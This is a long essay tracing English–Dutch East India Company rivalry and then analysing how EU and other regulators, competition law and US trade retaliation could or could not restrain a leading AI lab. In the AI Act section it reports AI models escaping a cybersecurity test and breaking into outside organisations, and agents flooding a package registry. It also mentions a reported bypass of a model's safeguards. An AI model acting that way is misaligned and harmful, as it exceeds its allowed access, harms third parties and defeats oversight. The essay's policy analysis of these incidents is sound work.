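*Competitive Collaboration* (Ruoss 2017) puts the Dutch company's starting capital at 6.4 million guilders, or about £580,000 at the rate of 11 guilders to the pound that the company used in 1654. The English company raised about £68,000 for its first voyage, roughly an eighth as much.

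| | English company | Dutch company |
|---|---|---|
| First capital | About £68,000 | About £580,000 |
| First investors | 219 | More than 1,100 in Amsterdam alone |
| How long investors committed their money | Three or four years at a time | Permanently, within about a decade |
| First grant of monopoly | 15 years | 21 years |
| Powers in Asia under the first charter | Trade, and discipline over its own people | Trade, alliances, lawmaking, and war and peace |

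English investors expected their money back within a few years, so their company could hardly pay for forts that might take decades to earn a return. The Dutch Republic was fighting Spain for its independence and wanted its company to attack Spanish and Portuguese bases in Asia. The English company did not gain a comparable right, to make war on non-Christian rulers, until 1661.

The companies also had different relationships with their own governments. Many Dutch directors were mayors or sat in the Republic's assemblies, so the government was unlikely to turn against the company. English kings were often short of cash and could license a competitor if the English company refused them a loan.

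### Two governments take over the quarrel

The Dutch company pressed local rulers into contracts to sell their spices only to it. In 1611 an English captain, David Middleton, reported on his return that merchants in the Banda Islands and the Moluccas, where the world's nutmeg and cloves grew, had refused to trade with him because of these contracts. His brother Robert, a director of the English company, went to Amsterdam to seek a deal between the companies, "without troubling of either states". While he was away, the other directors asked the English government for help, and King James I took over the dispute.

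In 1613 the Dutch sent Hugo Grotius, a jurist famous for arguing that the seas were free to all, to a conference in London. The English used his own arguments to claim the same freedom to trade in the East Indies. Grotius replied that the Dutch had paid for the war against Spain and Portugal there, so the English could not share the benefits without helping to pay. The talks failed, and in a letter summarised in British History Online's *East Indies*, King James suggested leaving the differences to a future treaty. A second conference, at The Hague in 1615, considered an alliance against Spain but also ended without agreement.

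Ruoss argues that neither meeting was really a negotiation between the companies. The leading Dutch politician, Johan van Oldenbarnevelt, later admitted he had sent Grotius to London mainly to explain a Dutch religious dispute to English bishops.

By 1618 the companies' ships were fighting around Java. In early 1619 the English bombarded the small Dutch fort at Jakarta, which soon became Batavia, the Dutch capital in Asia. The fort survived only because a neighbouring Asian government, the sultanate of Bantam, intervened.

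The English and Dutch governments wanted each other's support against Spain, so in July 1619 they made the companies partners. The English were to get a third of the trade in the spice islands. The companies would share the cost of twenty warships, and a Council of Defence with four members from each company would direct the fleet. On paper, this strongly restrained the Dutch company, which now had to consult its competitor about war.

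Jan Pietersz. Coen, the Dutch governor-general, was furious and wrote to his directors that the English had "not a grain of sand on the beach" in the spice islands. He then largely carried on with his own plans. In 1621 he conquered the Banda Islands, and his forces killed, enslaved or drove out most of the inhabitants. The English company had too few ships and too little money to stop him. Over the 1620s the Dutch sent at least 23,700 men to Asia, more than half of them soldiers and other military staff.

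Under the partnership, English traders lived as tenants at Dutch forts and were held responsible for Dutch conduct. In 1622 Mughal officials in western India demanded that the English compensate merchants whom the Dutch had robbed, because the two companies "were joined as one".

### Amboyna

On the island of Ambon, which the English called Amboyna, the companies made their traders share houses, hoping to build trust. *From Competition to Conspiracy*, a chapter by the historian Alison Games, describes how fear of conspiracies took hold instead. In early 1623 Dutch officials accused the English of plotting with Japanese soldiers to seize the Dutch fort. They tortured the suspects, then executed ten Englishmen and a group of the Japanese. Dutch historians have tended to believe in the plot, while English writers have called the executions a massacre.

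The news reached London in 1624, just as James was preparing to send troops to help the Dutch against Spain. He approved pay for 6,000 soldiers anyway. England's government had the means to punish the Dutch company, but it put the alliance first.

Both companies used Amboyna to win support at home. The English directors told King James that they had voted to give up the trade, warned that losing it would impoverish the country, and urged him to seize Dutch ships in the Channel. A Dutch pamphlet, probably written by someone close to the VOC, argued that the English had committed treason against the Republic and that an attack on the company's officials was therefore an attack on Dutch sovereignty.

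The English appeal partly backfired. James concluded that if the company could not manage the Asian trade, he might enter it himself, and in 1637 his son Charles I licensed a competing group of English merchants. A company that tells its government that foreigners are winning can gain the government's help, but it can also make the government doubt the company's competence.

Compensation came only in 1654, after a naval war that went badly for the Dutch. Each company submitted claims to arbitrators appointed by the two governments, the English for £2,695,999 and the Dutch for £2,069,861. The arbitrators awarded the English company £85,000, about 3 percent of its claim, and the small nutmeg island of Run. They gave the victims' heirs another £3,650.

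Ruoss thinks the Dutch directors accepted the award calmly because it cancelled all earlier claims against them and they feared the English navy. They gave up little territory. The Dutch company delayed handing over Run until 1665, retook it when war broke out again, and kept it under the peace of 1667.

Japan got a quicker result from the same company. In 1628, after a violent quarrel with Pieter Nuyts, the Dutch governor on Taiwan, the Japanese authorities stopped Dutch trade. Four years later the company handed Nuyts over as a prisoner. The historian Adam Clulow has shown that the company gave up its claims to sovereign powers in Japan and presented itself as a loyal servant of the shogun, the country's military ruler. The shogun could make such demands because the company wanted Japanese silver and no other government could supply it.

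### Ports that neither company controlled

Asian rulers elsewhere also limited the Dutch company, often by trading with everybody. Mostert (2018) describes how Makassar, on Sulawesi, became a major market where Europeans and Asians bought spices in defiance of the Dutch monopoly. English traders depended on this port and on Bantam. As long as both stayed independent, the English could compete in the region without an expensive network of forts.

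The Dutch forced the English out of Makassar in 1667. Bantam was harder to deal with, because its sultan, Ageng Tirtayasa, bought English weapons and distrusted the Dutch. He handed the throne to his son Haji in 1676 but kept much of his influence, and the two eventually went to war. In March 1682 Dutch troops landed to support Haji, who then expelled the English.

The news took a year to reach London. In the meantime, Ageng's ambassadors arrived there and met the king. Sir Josiah Child, the English company's governor, sent them home with gunpowder and weapons for 6,000 men, unaware that Bantam had already fallen.

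When the English complained, the Dutch directors told them to take it up with Haji, since a sovereign could choose whom to admit. The English had made much the same argument against the Dutch in the 1660s, after the VOC attacked the Indian port of Cochin. Talks in London in 1685 broke down in insults, and the two boards never met again. The English never recovered their base at Bantam.

Competition was a better check on the Dutch company in the pepper trade than in the spice islands. Nutmeg and cloves came from a few small islands, which the Dutch could garrison. Pepper grew in Java, Sumatra and southern India, and had too many sellers for one company to control. While the Dutch were securing Ceylon and the Malabar coast in the 1670s, the English steadily increased their share of the pepper trade on Java and Sumatra. However, this competition did more to limit the Dutch company's profits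 than to limit its use of force.

### How rivalry strengthened both companies

Each company used the other to justify its own military expansion. In 1619 Dutch officials on Java warned their directors that the English had begun "a general war" against them, and Coen asked for and received more ships, soldiers and money.

The English company learned from its defeats. In 1657 it obtained a new charter and adopted permanent capital, as the Dutch had done decades earlier. After losing Bantam, Child warned the English government that the Dutch could take over the whole Indian trade within two years. He proposed that the company send about twenty warships against Batavia and asked the king to add five or six frigates. The fleet never sailed, but in 1689 Child could boast that the company had the same powers as its Dutch competitor.

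Historians disagree about where Child got his programme. Steven Pincus traces it to English politics of the time, particularly the Tory belief that wealth came from land. Ruoss thinks it owed more to thirty years of studying and imitating the Dutch. On either account, fear of the Dutch company helped justify making the English one more powerful.

The companies also had a common interest in monopoly. In 1682 several independent English merchants were fitting out ships for Asia, and the Dutch ambassador in London reported that opening the trade to all Englishmen would harm both companies. He was pleased when the king renewed the English company's exclusive rights. The Dutch directors preferred one large English competitor to dozens of small ones.

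When the English company turned to conquest, the Mughal Empire stopped it. The company went to war with the empire in 1686, and Mughal forces invaded Bombay in 1689. The company had to ask the emperor's pardon and pay a fine before it could trade again. According to Phillips and Sharman, the emperor ruled more than 100 million people and commanded hundreds of thousands of cavalry. No European competitor in India had comparable power.

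### Bengal and the battle near Chinsurah

Mughal power, the strongest check on the English company, declined in the eighteenth century. In 1757 the company's army under Robert Clive captured the French trading post at Chandernagore, then defeated the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal at Plassey with the help of conspirators in the nawab's camp. The company put one of them, Mir Jafar, on the throne.

The Dutch had a trading post nearby at Chinsurah, and English control of Bengal threatened their business in cloth, opium and saltpetre. In 1759 the Dutch company sent seven ships and about 1,500 soldiers from Batavia up the Hooghly River. Mir Jafar, who had grown tired of his English protectors, seems to have encouraged the expedition.

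Clive attacked although Britain and the Dutch Republic were at peace. English ships captured the Dutch squadron, and on 25 November his troops routed the Dutch soldiers near Chinsurah in about half an hour. The Dutch accepted the blame, paid compensation and agreed to keep no more than 125 European soldiers in Bengal.

The Dutch acted against the English company two years after Plassey, when it already controlled Bengal's ruler. A later attempt would have been even harder. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, too weak to refuse, gave the English company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. It could then use the taxes of one of India's richest provinces to pay its army, while the Dutch company in Bengal still relied mainly on trade.

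### Bankruptcy and Parliament

Britain went to war with the Dutch Republic in December 1780, chiefly because Dutch merchants were trading with its enemies, including the American rebels. The British captured Dutch merchant ships, disrupted the Dutch company's shipping to and from Europe, and took several of its bases in India and Ceylon. A French fleet saved the Dutch colony at the Cape of Good Hope. In the 1784 peace treaty, the Republic gave up the Indian port of Negapatam and let British ships trade freely in the eastern seas, which the Dutch company had spent almost two centuries trying to prevent.

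The war severely damaged the Dutch company, which was already in trouble. Phillips and Sharman note that for most of the eighteenth century it spent more on governing its territories than it earned from trade. The war left it with debts it could not repay. The Dutch state took over its management in 1796 and let its charter expire at the end of 1799. British sea power hastened the company's end, but its own conquests had already weakened it.

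The English company also ran into financial trouble, but its government intervened much sooner. By 1772 the company faced heavy military costs, unsold tea and the aftermath of a famine that had killed millions in Bengal. It asked the British government for a loan and received £1.4 million, but Parliament demanded more control in return. The Regulating Act of 1773 created a governor-general and council for Bengal, named the first people to hold these posts, and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence on Indian government and revenue.

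The Act worked badly, partly because the new council spent years fighting the governor-general, Warren Hastings. In 1784 Parliament passed a stronger law, Pitt's India Act. It set up a Board of Control, made up of ministers and other royal advisers, which could direct the company's political and military decisions.

Parliament could do this because the company still depended on Britain. It needed the loan, its charter came up for renewal, and it sold its goods in London, where most of its directors lived. Its army in Bengal could not protect them from Parliament.

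Rivalry did indirectly help Parliament restrain the English company. Phillips and Sharman argue that wars with European competitors and Indian states raised the cost of running a company-state until it could no longer both govern and make a profit. These wars, which for the English company included long struggles with the French in southern India, pushed it towards a government that was becoming better able to run an empire. This took more than 150 years, and by then the company ruled tens of millions of people.

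Parliament's control also did little to protect the people the company might conquer next. The 1784 Act declared that schemes of conquest in India were "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation", but the company's territory kept growing for another seventy years, often with the support of the ministers who were supposed to restrain it.

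## Can foreign regulators and competition authorities restrain an American AI firm?

Japan once stopped the Dutch East India Company's trade until the company handed over one of its governors. A modern government can also close its market to a foreign firm, but regulators usually start with milder measures, such as requests for documents, fines and orders to change a contract. These matter to an AI firm that wants to sell abroad, but much less to one that can do without foreign customers or uses its best model only internally.

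### Legal power over a company abroad

A state's laws normally apply on its own territory. Competition law goes further under the effects doctrine, which lets a state act against conduct abroad that harms competition at home. An American court adopted the doctrine in 1945 in a case against the aluminium producer Alcoa. The court ruled that foreign companies could break American law by agreeing abroad to limit production, if they meant to affect imports into the United States and did so. In a 2017 case about the chipmaker Intel, the EU's highest court accepted a similar test, which covers foreign conduct with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. If an American lab signed contracts in Texas that reserved most of the world's AI chips, the European Commission could investigate, because European developers would run short.

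The Commission, the EU's executive, can even block mergers between foreign companies. In 2001 it stopped General Electric from buying Honeywell, although both companies were American and the US Justice Department had approved the deal. But this power has limits. In 2022 the Commission blocked another American merger, between Illumina and the cancer-testing company Grail, which had no sales in Europe. Two years later, the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had lacked the authority to review the merger.

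Other rules are conditions of selling in a market. The EU's AI Act covers any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based, and requires those based outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

Such rules can also change what a company does in the rest of the world, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. If the market with the strictest rules is too valuable to leave, a company may follow those rules everywhere because making two versions of a product costs more than making one. Apple put USB-C ports on its new iPhones worldwide in 2023, ahead of an EU law that required them only on phones sold in Europe.

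How far a European AI rule reaches beyond Europe probably depends on whether it covers a model's development or its sale. Training a frontier model twice would be very expensive, so European rules on training or testing would shape the version that everyone gets. A firm can more easily limit the effect of sales rules to Europe, by offering different terms there or delaying the release. In 2024 Apple held back its new AI features from European iPhones, citing EU rules, and released them there the following spring.

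### The AI Act

Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they train them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which is presumed for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

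The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, limit the model's sale or withdraw it from the EU (European Commission, *Article 93*). The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that refuses one can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

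The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office still sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

Its first major case concerns AI agents that attacked outsiders. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. Google described a similar incident in September, when a Gemini model got into three companies' systems (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

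In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail, including whether the attacks had affected any organisations in the EU. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December, about five months after OpenAI's disclosure.

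### Gatekeepers and dominant firms

The EU can also use two sets of competition rules, which carry larger fines than the AI Act.

| | AI Act | Digital Markets Act | EU competition law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of general-purpose models offered in the EU, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ training calculations | Companies worth €75 billion, or with €7.5 billion of yearly EU sales, whose platform has 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU | Any company that harms competition in the EU, with extra duties for dominant firms |
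| Strongest order | Withdraw the model from the EU | Sell part of the business, after repeated violations | Sell part of the business |
| Maximum fine, as a share of worldwide annual turnover | 3% | 10%, or 20% for repeat offences | 10% |
| Recent use | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, October 2026 | Fines for Apple and Meta, April 2025 | Order to Meta, June 2026 |

The Digital Markets Act sets rules for large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, so the European Commission does not have to prove in each case that they have harmed competition. For example, gatekeepers may not rank their own services above competitors' in search results. The Commission named Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft as gatekeepers in 2023 and added Booking in 2024. The Act covers services such as search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but not AI models as such. A popular chatbot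 might count as a search engine or an assistant. But a lab that sold mainly to businesses could become extremely powerful without reaching 45 million European users, one of the Act's usual thresholds for naming a gatekeeper.

The Act may therefore do more to help a leading lab's competitors than to restrain the lab. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings, with a six-month timetable, to specify what Google must share with other AI developers. The proceedings cover the Android features that Gemini uses and data from Google's search engine.

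The Commission has imposed penalties under the Act fairly quickly, but they have been small. In April 2025, thirteen months after opening its investigations, it fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from directing customers to cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million for making users either pay or agree to let it combine their personal data. Both companies appealed. Ordinary competition cases usually take longer. The Commission began investigating Google's advertising technology in June 2021 and did not fine the company until September 2025, when it imposed a penalty of €2.95 billion. Google also appealed.

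### The WhatsApp order

The Commission can act faster through interim measures, which are temporary orders issued during a competition investigation to prevent serious and irreparable harm. It used them in June 2026 in a case about AI.

In October 2025, Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses to exclude other developers' general-purpose chatbots, which left its own assistant as the only one. That December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban, and the European Commission opened its own investigation. Meta then offered to let competitors back for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, said that competitors could not afford the fee (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

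On 9 June the European Commission gave Meta five working days to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp. This was its first interim order in a competition case since 2019, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, and Meta could be fined up to 10 percent of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta called the decision "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the full decision, published in October, rejected Meta's claims that competitors did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them.

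The Commission took about six months from opening the case to issuing the order. The remedy was unusually simple, because Meta only had to restore terms it had offered before. Meta complained that the order would benefit OpenAI. Competition law protects a frontier lab when a platform shuts it out, so the same order can check one powerful firm and strengthen another.

### Britain and Asia

Britain has a law much like the Digital Markets Act, but its Competition and Markets Authority writes separate rules for each company. In October 2025 the authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, so it can now impose such rules on Google and fine it up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover for breaking them. The decision covers the AI summaries in Google's search results but not the Gemini assistant. The authority has had less success with the ties between cloud companies and AI labs. In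 March 2025, after an inquiry of more than a year, it concluded that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control.

Japan's competition authority ordered Google in April 2025 to stop requiring phone manufacturers to feature its search engine and browser prominently on their devices. A separate Japanese law on smartphone software took full effect that December. It allows fines of 20 percent of a company's domestic sales of the relevant service, and Apple responded by opening its Japanese iPhones to other app stores. Both measures concern phones, but companies could use the same kinds of contract to promote their AI assistants.

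South Korea has had a general AI law since January 2026. It requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative, but its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to collect fines for at least the first year.

China's actions against American technology companies have followed the course of its trade dispute with the United States. China announced a competition investigation of Google on the day new American tariffs took effect in February 2025, and reportedly dropped it in September. That month, its regulator made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the terms of a merger approval. China has much less power over OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither offers its models there.

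### What a fine would cost

Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A firm that earned as much in every quarter would have annual revenue of

4 × $17 billion = $68 billion.

The maximum fine would be 3 percent of this revenue, or $2.04 billion, under the AI Act and 10 percent, or $6.8 billion, under competition law. Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon and Google an average of about $28 billion a year for computing. The larger fine would equal about a quarter of that amount, and the smaller about 7 percent.

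Regulators rarely impose fines close to the maximum. Apple's €500 million fine was about 0.15 percent of its annual revenue. The same share of the $68 billion in this example is roughly $100 million, or about 13 hours of the firm's revenue. Rapid growth makes fines even smaller relative to current revenue, because the Commission calculates the ceiling from the previous financial year. If the firm's revenue tripled in a year, a fine of 3 percent of the previous year's revenue would be only 1 percent of its current revenue.

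Daily penalties would be harder to ignore. Under competition law and the Digital Markets Act, the Commission can charge a company up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day it disobeys an order. For this firm, the maximum would be about $9.3 million a day, or $3.4 billion a year.

### A firm that can leave, or that customers need

A company can also escape future fines by leaving the market. If a fifth of the firm's revenue came from the EU and a quarter of that was profit, it would earn $3.4 billion a year in profit there. The $2.04 billion fine would take 60 percent of one year's European profit, and the $6.8 billion fine would take two years' worth. A firm that expected to sell in Europe for another decade would pay either fine and stay. It might leave if the Commission demanded something worth more to it than the whole European market, such as access for competitors to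 its best model.

Companies more often withdraw a single product than leave a market. Meta has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada since August 2023 to avoid paying Canadian publishers under a new law. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said days later that it had no plans to leave. A firm that did leave could take most of its assets with it. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign governments' fines, so the Commission would have to collect from whatever property or customer payments remained within its reach.

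If a regulator bans a model from sale, its own country's businesses lose access to it too. In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. This did little harm to Italian businesses, because ChatGPT was only four months old and few of them relied on it. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data and a check on users' ages.

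The American order of June 2026 gave Europeans some idea of what a ban would be like once businesses depended on a model. European officials who cut off a leading model would face complaints from businesses at home and perhaps retaliation from Washington. They could withstand that pressure more easily while another developer sold a model nearly as good. If one firm's models became far better than the rest, a ban would harm Europe more, although the reasons for imposing one would also be stronger.

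A ban might also do little to slow the firm down. In the example, the firm would lose a fifth of its revenue, which would hurt if it needed the money to buy more chips. But it could switch the chips that had served European customers to research.

### What regulators could do within months

Regulators' quickest formal power is to request information. The AI Office sent its first request three weeks after it gained the power to do so, and OpenAI has signed a code of practice under which it must report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Officials can use these tools to learn what a firm is doing, but not to stop it.

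Merger review is about as quick in the EU as in the United States, with a first stage that normally takes 25 working days. In both places, it is a weak check on a lab that grows by building its own data centres rather than buying other companies.

Interim measures could plausibly arrive within six months, judging from the WhatsApp case. In Davidson's nine-month example, the firm's capital doubles every month. If the Commission opened a case at the start and issued an order six months later, the firm's capital would by then equal 16 percent of everyone else's, and the order would cover only the conduct under investigation.

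The Commission's power to withdraw a model could work as quickly as Italy's order did, but it has never been used. The Commission would probably want to evaluate the model first, and the firm could challenge the decision in court. Cases that lead to large fines or break-up orders last years. Foreign regulators are therefore better placed to change a contract or delay a product than to halt a firm's growth, and they would need to open their cases while the firm still wanted European customers.

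### Models that stay inside the firm

A lab that had automated its research could gain most of its power from a model it never sold. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such a model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) calls this an open question and sets out the arguments on both sides.

Read literally, the EU AI Act does not cover internal models. Its duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer places a model on the EU market, and its definition of these models excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before release to the market. The preamble adds that the duties do not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

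The argument that the Act covers internal models relies on its distinction between a model and a system, which is a model combined with the software and tools that let it do something. Under the preamble, a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service has also placed the model on the market. A lab could hardly automate its research without giving the model tools and access to computers, which would turn it into a system. Pistillo finds this argument persuasive and thinks the Act's exemption for scientific research is too narrow to cover work aimed at a commercial product, such as training the next model for sale.

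Whether the EU AI Act requires a firm to report an incident may depend on whether the firm has released a model involved in it. An internal OpenAI model that the company did not intend to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, while the incident was under way. The paper argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and that OpenAI's report then had to cover the internal model too. If only the internal model had taken part, OpenAI might have had no duty to report anything. OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of software packages, with hundreds of uploads.

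Competition law applies to a company's conduct whether or not it sells the product in question, so a dominant lab that used a secret model to drive out its competitors could break EU law. But the European Commission would struggle to make the lab share the model. In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about Google's Android Auto that a dominant company may have to give a competitor access to a platform it built for others to use, even if the competitor could survive without it. If the company built something purely for its own use, competitors must still prove that they cannot do without it. WhatsApp was open to other chatbots before Meta excluded them, but a research model might never have had an outside user, so the stricter test could apply to it.

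Even on Pistillo's broader reading, the AI Act requires some link to Europe, such as staff there who use the system or its output. A lab that wanted to stay outside the Act could keep its research model away from its European offices. The Commission could still ask how the lab had used the models it sold in Europe to develop new ones, but it would have no clear right to inspect the research model.

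## When does a home government protect its leading firm from foreign pressure?

A foreign regulator that acts against an American company may end up in a dispute with the American government. On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million for steering users of its search engine and app store towards its own services. The next day President Trump announced a trade investigation of the EU and said the penalties would be "entirely reversed", as Superville and Binkley report in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (2026).

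The fine was only about a quarter of 1 percent of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Retaliation could cost Europe far more. The EU sells the United States roughly €500 billion of goods a year, so an extra 1 percent tariff would come to about €5 billion a year if trade did not shrink. American importers would pay it first, but European carmakers and winemakers, which have nothing to do with Google, would then have to cut their prices or lose sales.

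### Why governments shield their champions

A national champion is a company that a government treats as important to the country's wealth or power. Some reasons for protecting one are financial. The company employs voters, and a foreign tax on its sales leaves less profit for the home government to tax.

A home government may also protect a company that its armed forces and intelligence agencies depend on. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. EU officials can demand a model's source code under the AI Act, and a government whose intelligence agencies rely on that model has a reason to object.

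Companies and legislators also ask for protection. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he would work with Trump to resist foreign governments that were going after American companies. Two days before the Google fine, members of Congress urged Trump to investigate EU technology rules, according to *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). After Trump's announcement, a Google spokesman thanked the administration for its engagement.

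Governments also fear that a foreign competitor will win. Trump has said that digital taxes and regulations "give a complete pass to China's largest Tech Companies", a remark that ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that favours retaliation, quotes with approval. Such rules do reach Chinese companies, though they fall mostly on American ones. Of the first six companies that the EU named as gatekeepers, five were American and the sixth was ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Ireland's data regulator also fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025.

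### How a foreign rival can loosen control at home

Fear of a foreign competitor can also make a government less willing to restrain its own leading firm, especially when the competitor is close behind. Suppose a safety rule would delay each new American model by two months. If the best Chinese lab is twelve months behind, the rule still leaves a lead of ten months. If the Chinese lab is three months behind, the rule leaves a lead of only one month, and officials may decide that it is too risky.

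Companies know how persuasive it is to argue that restricting them would help foreign rivals. When Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018, a photographer captured his notes, which included a prepared answer warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, arguing that American firms needed to be free of cumbersome regulation to win the AI race. According to The Cairo Review, in June 2026 he rejected compulsory licensing of frontier models and instead created a voluntary scheme in which labs give the government access 30 days before release.

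A foreign lab that catches up with a dominant firm ends its monopoly, but it may also lead the firm's home government to drop its own restraints on the firm. The result is worst if the lab gets close enough to frighten Washington without catching up, because the firm may then keep its monopoly and be free of those restraints.

But rivalry can also lead to tighter control. The Cairo Review lists a Chinese breakthrough among the events that could push Washington towards taking over American labs' most important decisions. The June export order against Anthropic followed a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the commerce secretary also said he feared that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. Rivalry seems to weaken rules that would slow the firm's research and strengthen rules about who may use the results. A firm that gained its power from models it kept to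 itself could benefit from the weaker research rules and be little affected by the stronger rules on use.

### The tools of protection

The main American tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. It lets the US Trade Representative (USTR), the president's chief trade negotiator, investigate unreasonable or discriminatory foreign practices that burden American commerce. The USTR must seek talks with the foreign government and normally takes public comments and holds a hearing. The law generally allows a year for a decision. If the USTR finds against the foreign government, the United States can impose tariffs or restrict foreign services.

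Trump can threaten tariffs much faster than he can now impose them. He used to impose them quickly under emergency powers, but the Supreme Court ended that in February 2026. The remaining legal routes could take months, according to Accounting Today's *Macron brushes off Trump's 100% tariff threat on French wine*.

Retaliation can also target companies or individuals. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative named European companies that could face fees or restrictions, including SAP, DHL and the AI developer Mistral, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. France later turned to Mistral to reduce its dependence on American labs, so a penalty on Mistral would protect American firms both by punishing Europe and by weakening a competitor.

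A week after that threat, Secretary of State Marco Rubio barred five Europeans from the United States over the regulation of online speech. The best known was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who helped design the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content. The others worked for campaign groups. *The Trump Administration Targets Europe's Content Moderation Laws* (Propp, 2026) points out that Rubio spared serving officials, perhaps because the visa law restricts bans on them. The administration had gone further in Brazil, where it froze a Supreme Court judge's American assets but withdrew the sanctions several months later.

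Some governments forbid their companies to obey foreign orders. The EU has had such a blocking law since 1996, aimed at certain American sanctions. It worked badly after the United States renewed sanctions on Iran in 2018, because companies such as the French oil firm Total left Iran rather than risk their American business. A blocking law helps a firm that wants an excuse to disobey, but it doesn't reduce the value of the foreign market the firm could lose.

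The United States has no general law forbidding companies to comply with foreign demands, although it has long forbidden them to join the Arab League's boycott of Israel. In August 2025, however, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned more than a dozen technology companies that they could break existing US consumer law if they weakened Americans' privacy or censored Americans to satisfy European or British rules. That month the State Department also reportedly told its diplomats in Europe to lobby against the Digital Services Act.

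### What Washington threatened and what it got

| Foreign measure | American threat or action | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's digital services tax, June 2025 | Suspended trade talks | Canada dropped the tax two days later |
| EU fine for Google's advertising business, September 2025 | EU officials feared losing a trade deal | The EU delayed the fine for a few days, then imposed it |
| EU fine for X, December 2025 | Visa bans | The EU condemned the bans |
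| France's digital services tax, June 2026 | Threatened a 100% tariff on wine | France refused to drop the tax |
| Poland's planned digital services tax, June 2026 | Threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country with such a tax | Poland published its bill five weeks later |
| EU fine for Google's search and app store, July 2026 | Announced a Section 301 investigation and predicted a tariff | EU officials sought talks |

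A digital services tax is a levy, usually around 3 percent, on the revenue that large technology companies earn from a country's users. Canada was due to collect its first payments on 30 June 2025. Trump suspended trade talks over the tax on 27 June, and by 29 June Canada had agreed to rescind it, Fortune (2025) reported. The Government of Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025) gave 21 July as the target date for a trade deal. The two countries missed that date, and in August Trump raised his tariff on many Canadian goods to 35 percent. Canada still repealed the tax in March 2026.

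Canada sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States, so it could do little to resist. South Korea, which also relies heavily on American trade and military protection, promised in its own trade deal not to discriminate against American companies in digital policy.

The EU has been harder to influence. In September 2025, its trade commissioner questioned the planned penalty for Google's advertising business, and the European Commission postponed the announcement. The chairman of Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government on competition, objected that competition policy "must not become a pawn of the Trump administration" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Within days, the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion, and Trump threatened a Section 301 case, according to *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines* (Fortnam, 2025).

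American pressure may have had more effect than the short delay suggests, because outsiders can't see whether officials also set lower fines or decided not to open some cases. The Commission both negotiates trade deals and enforces competition law, and a professor interviewed in The Parliament Magazine's *Blackmail or realpolitik?* warned that the two jobs can interfere with each other.

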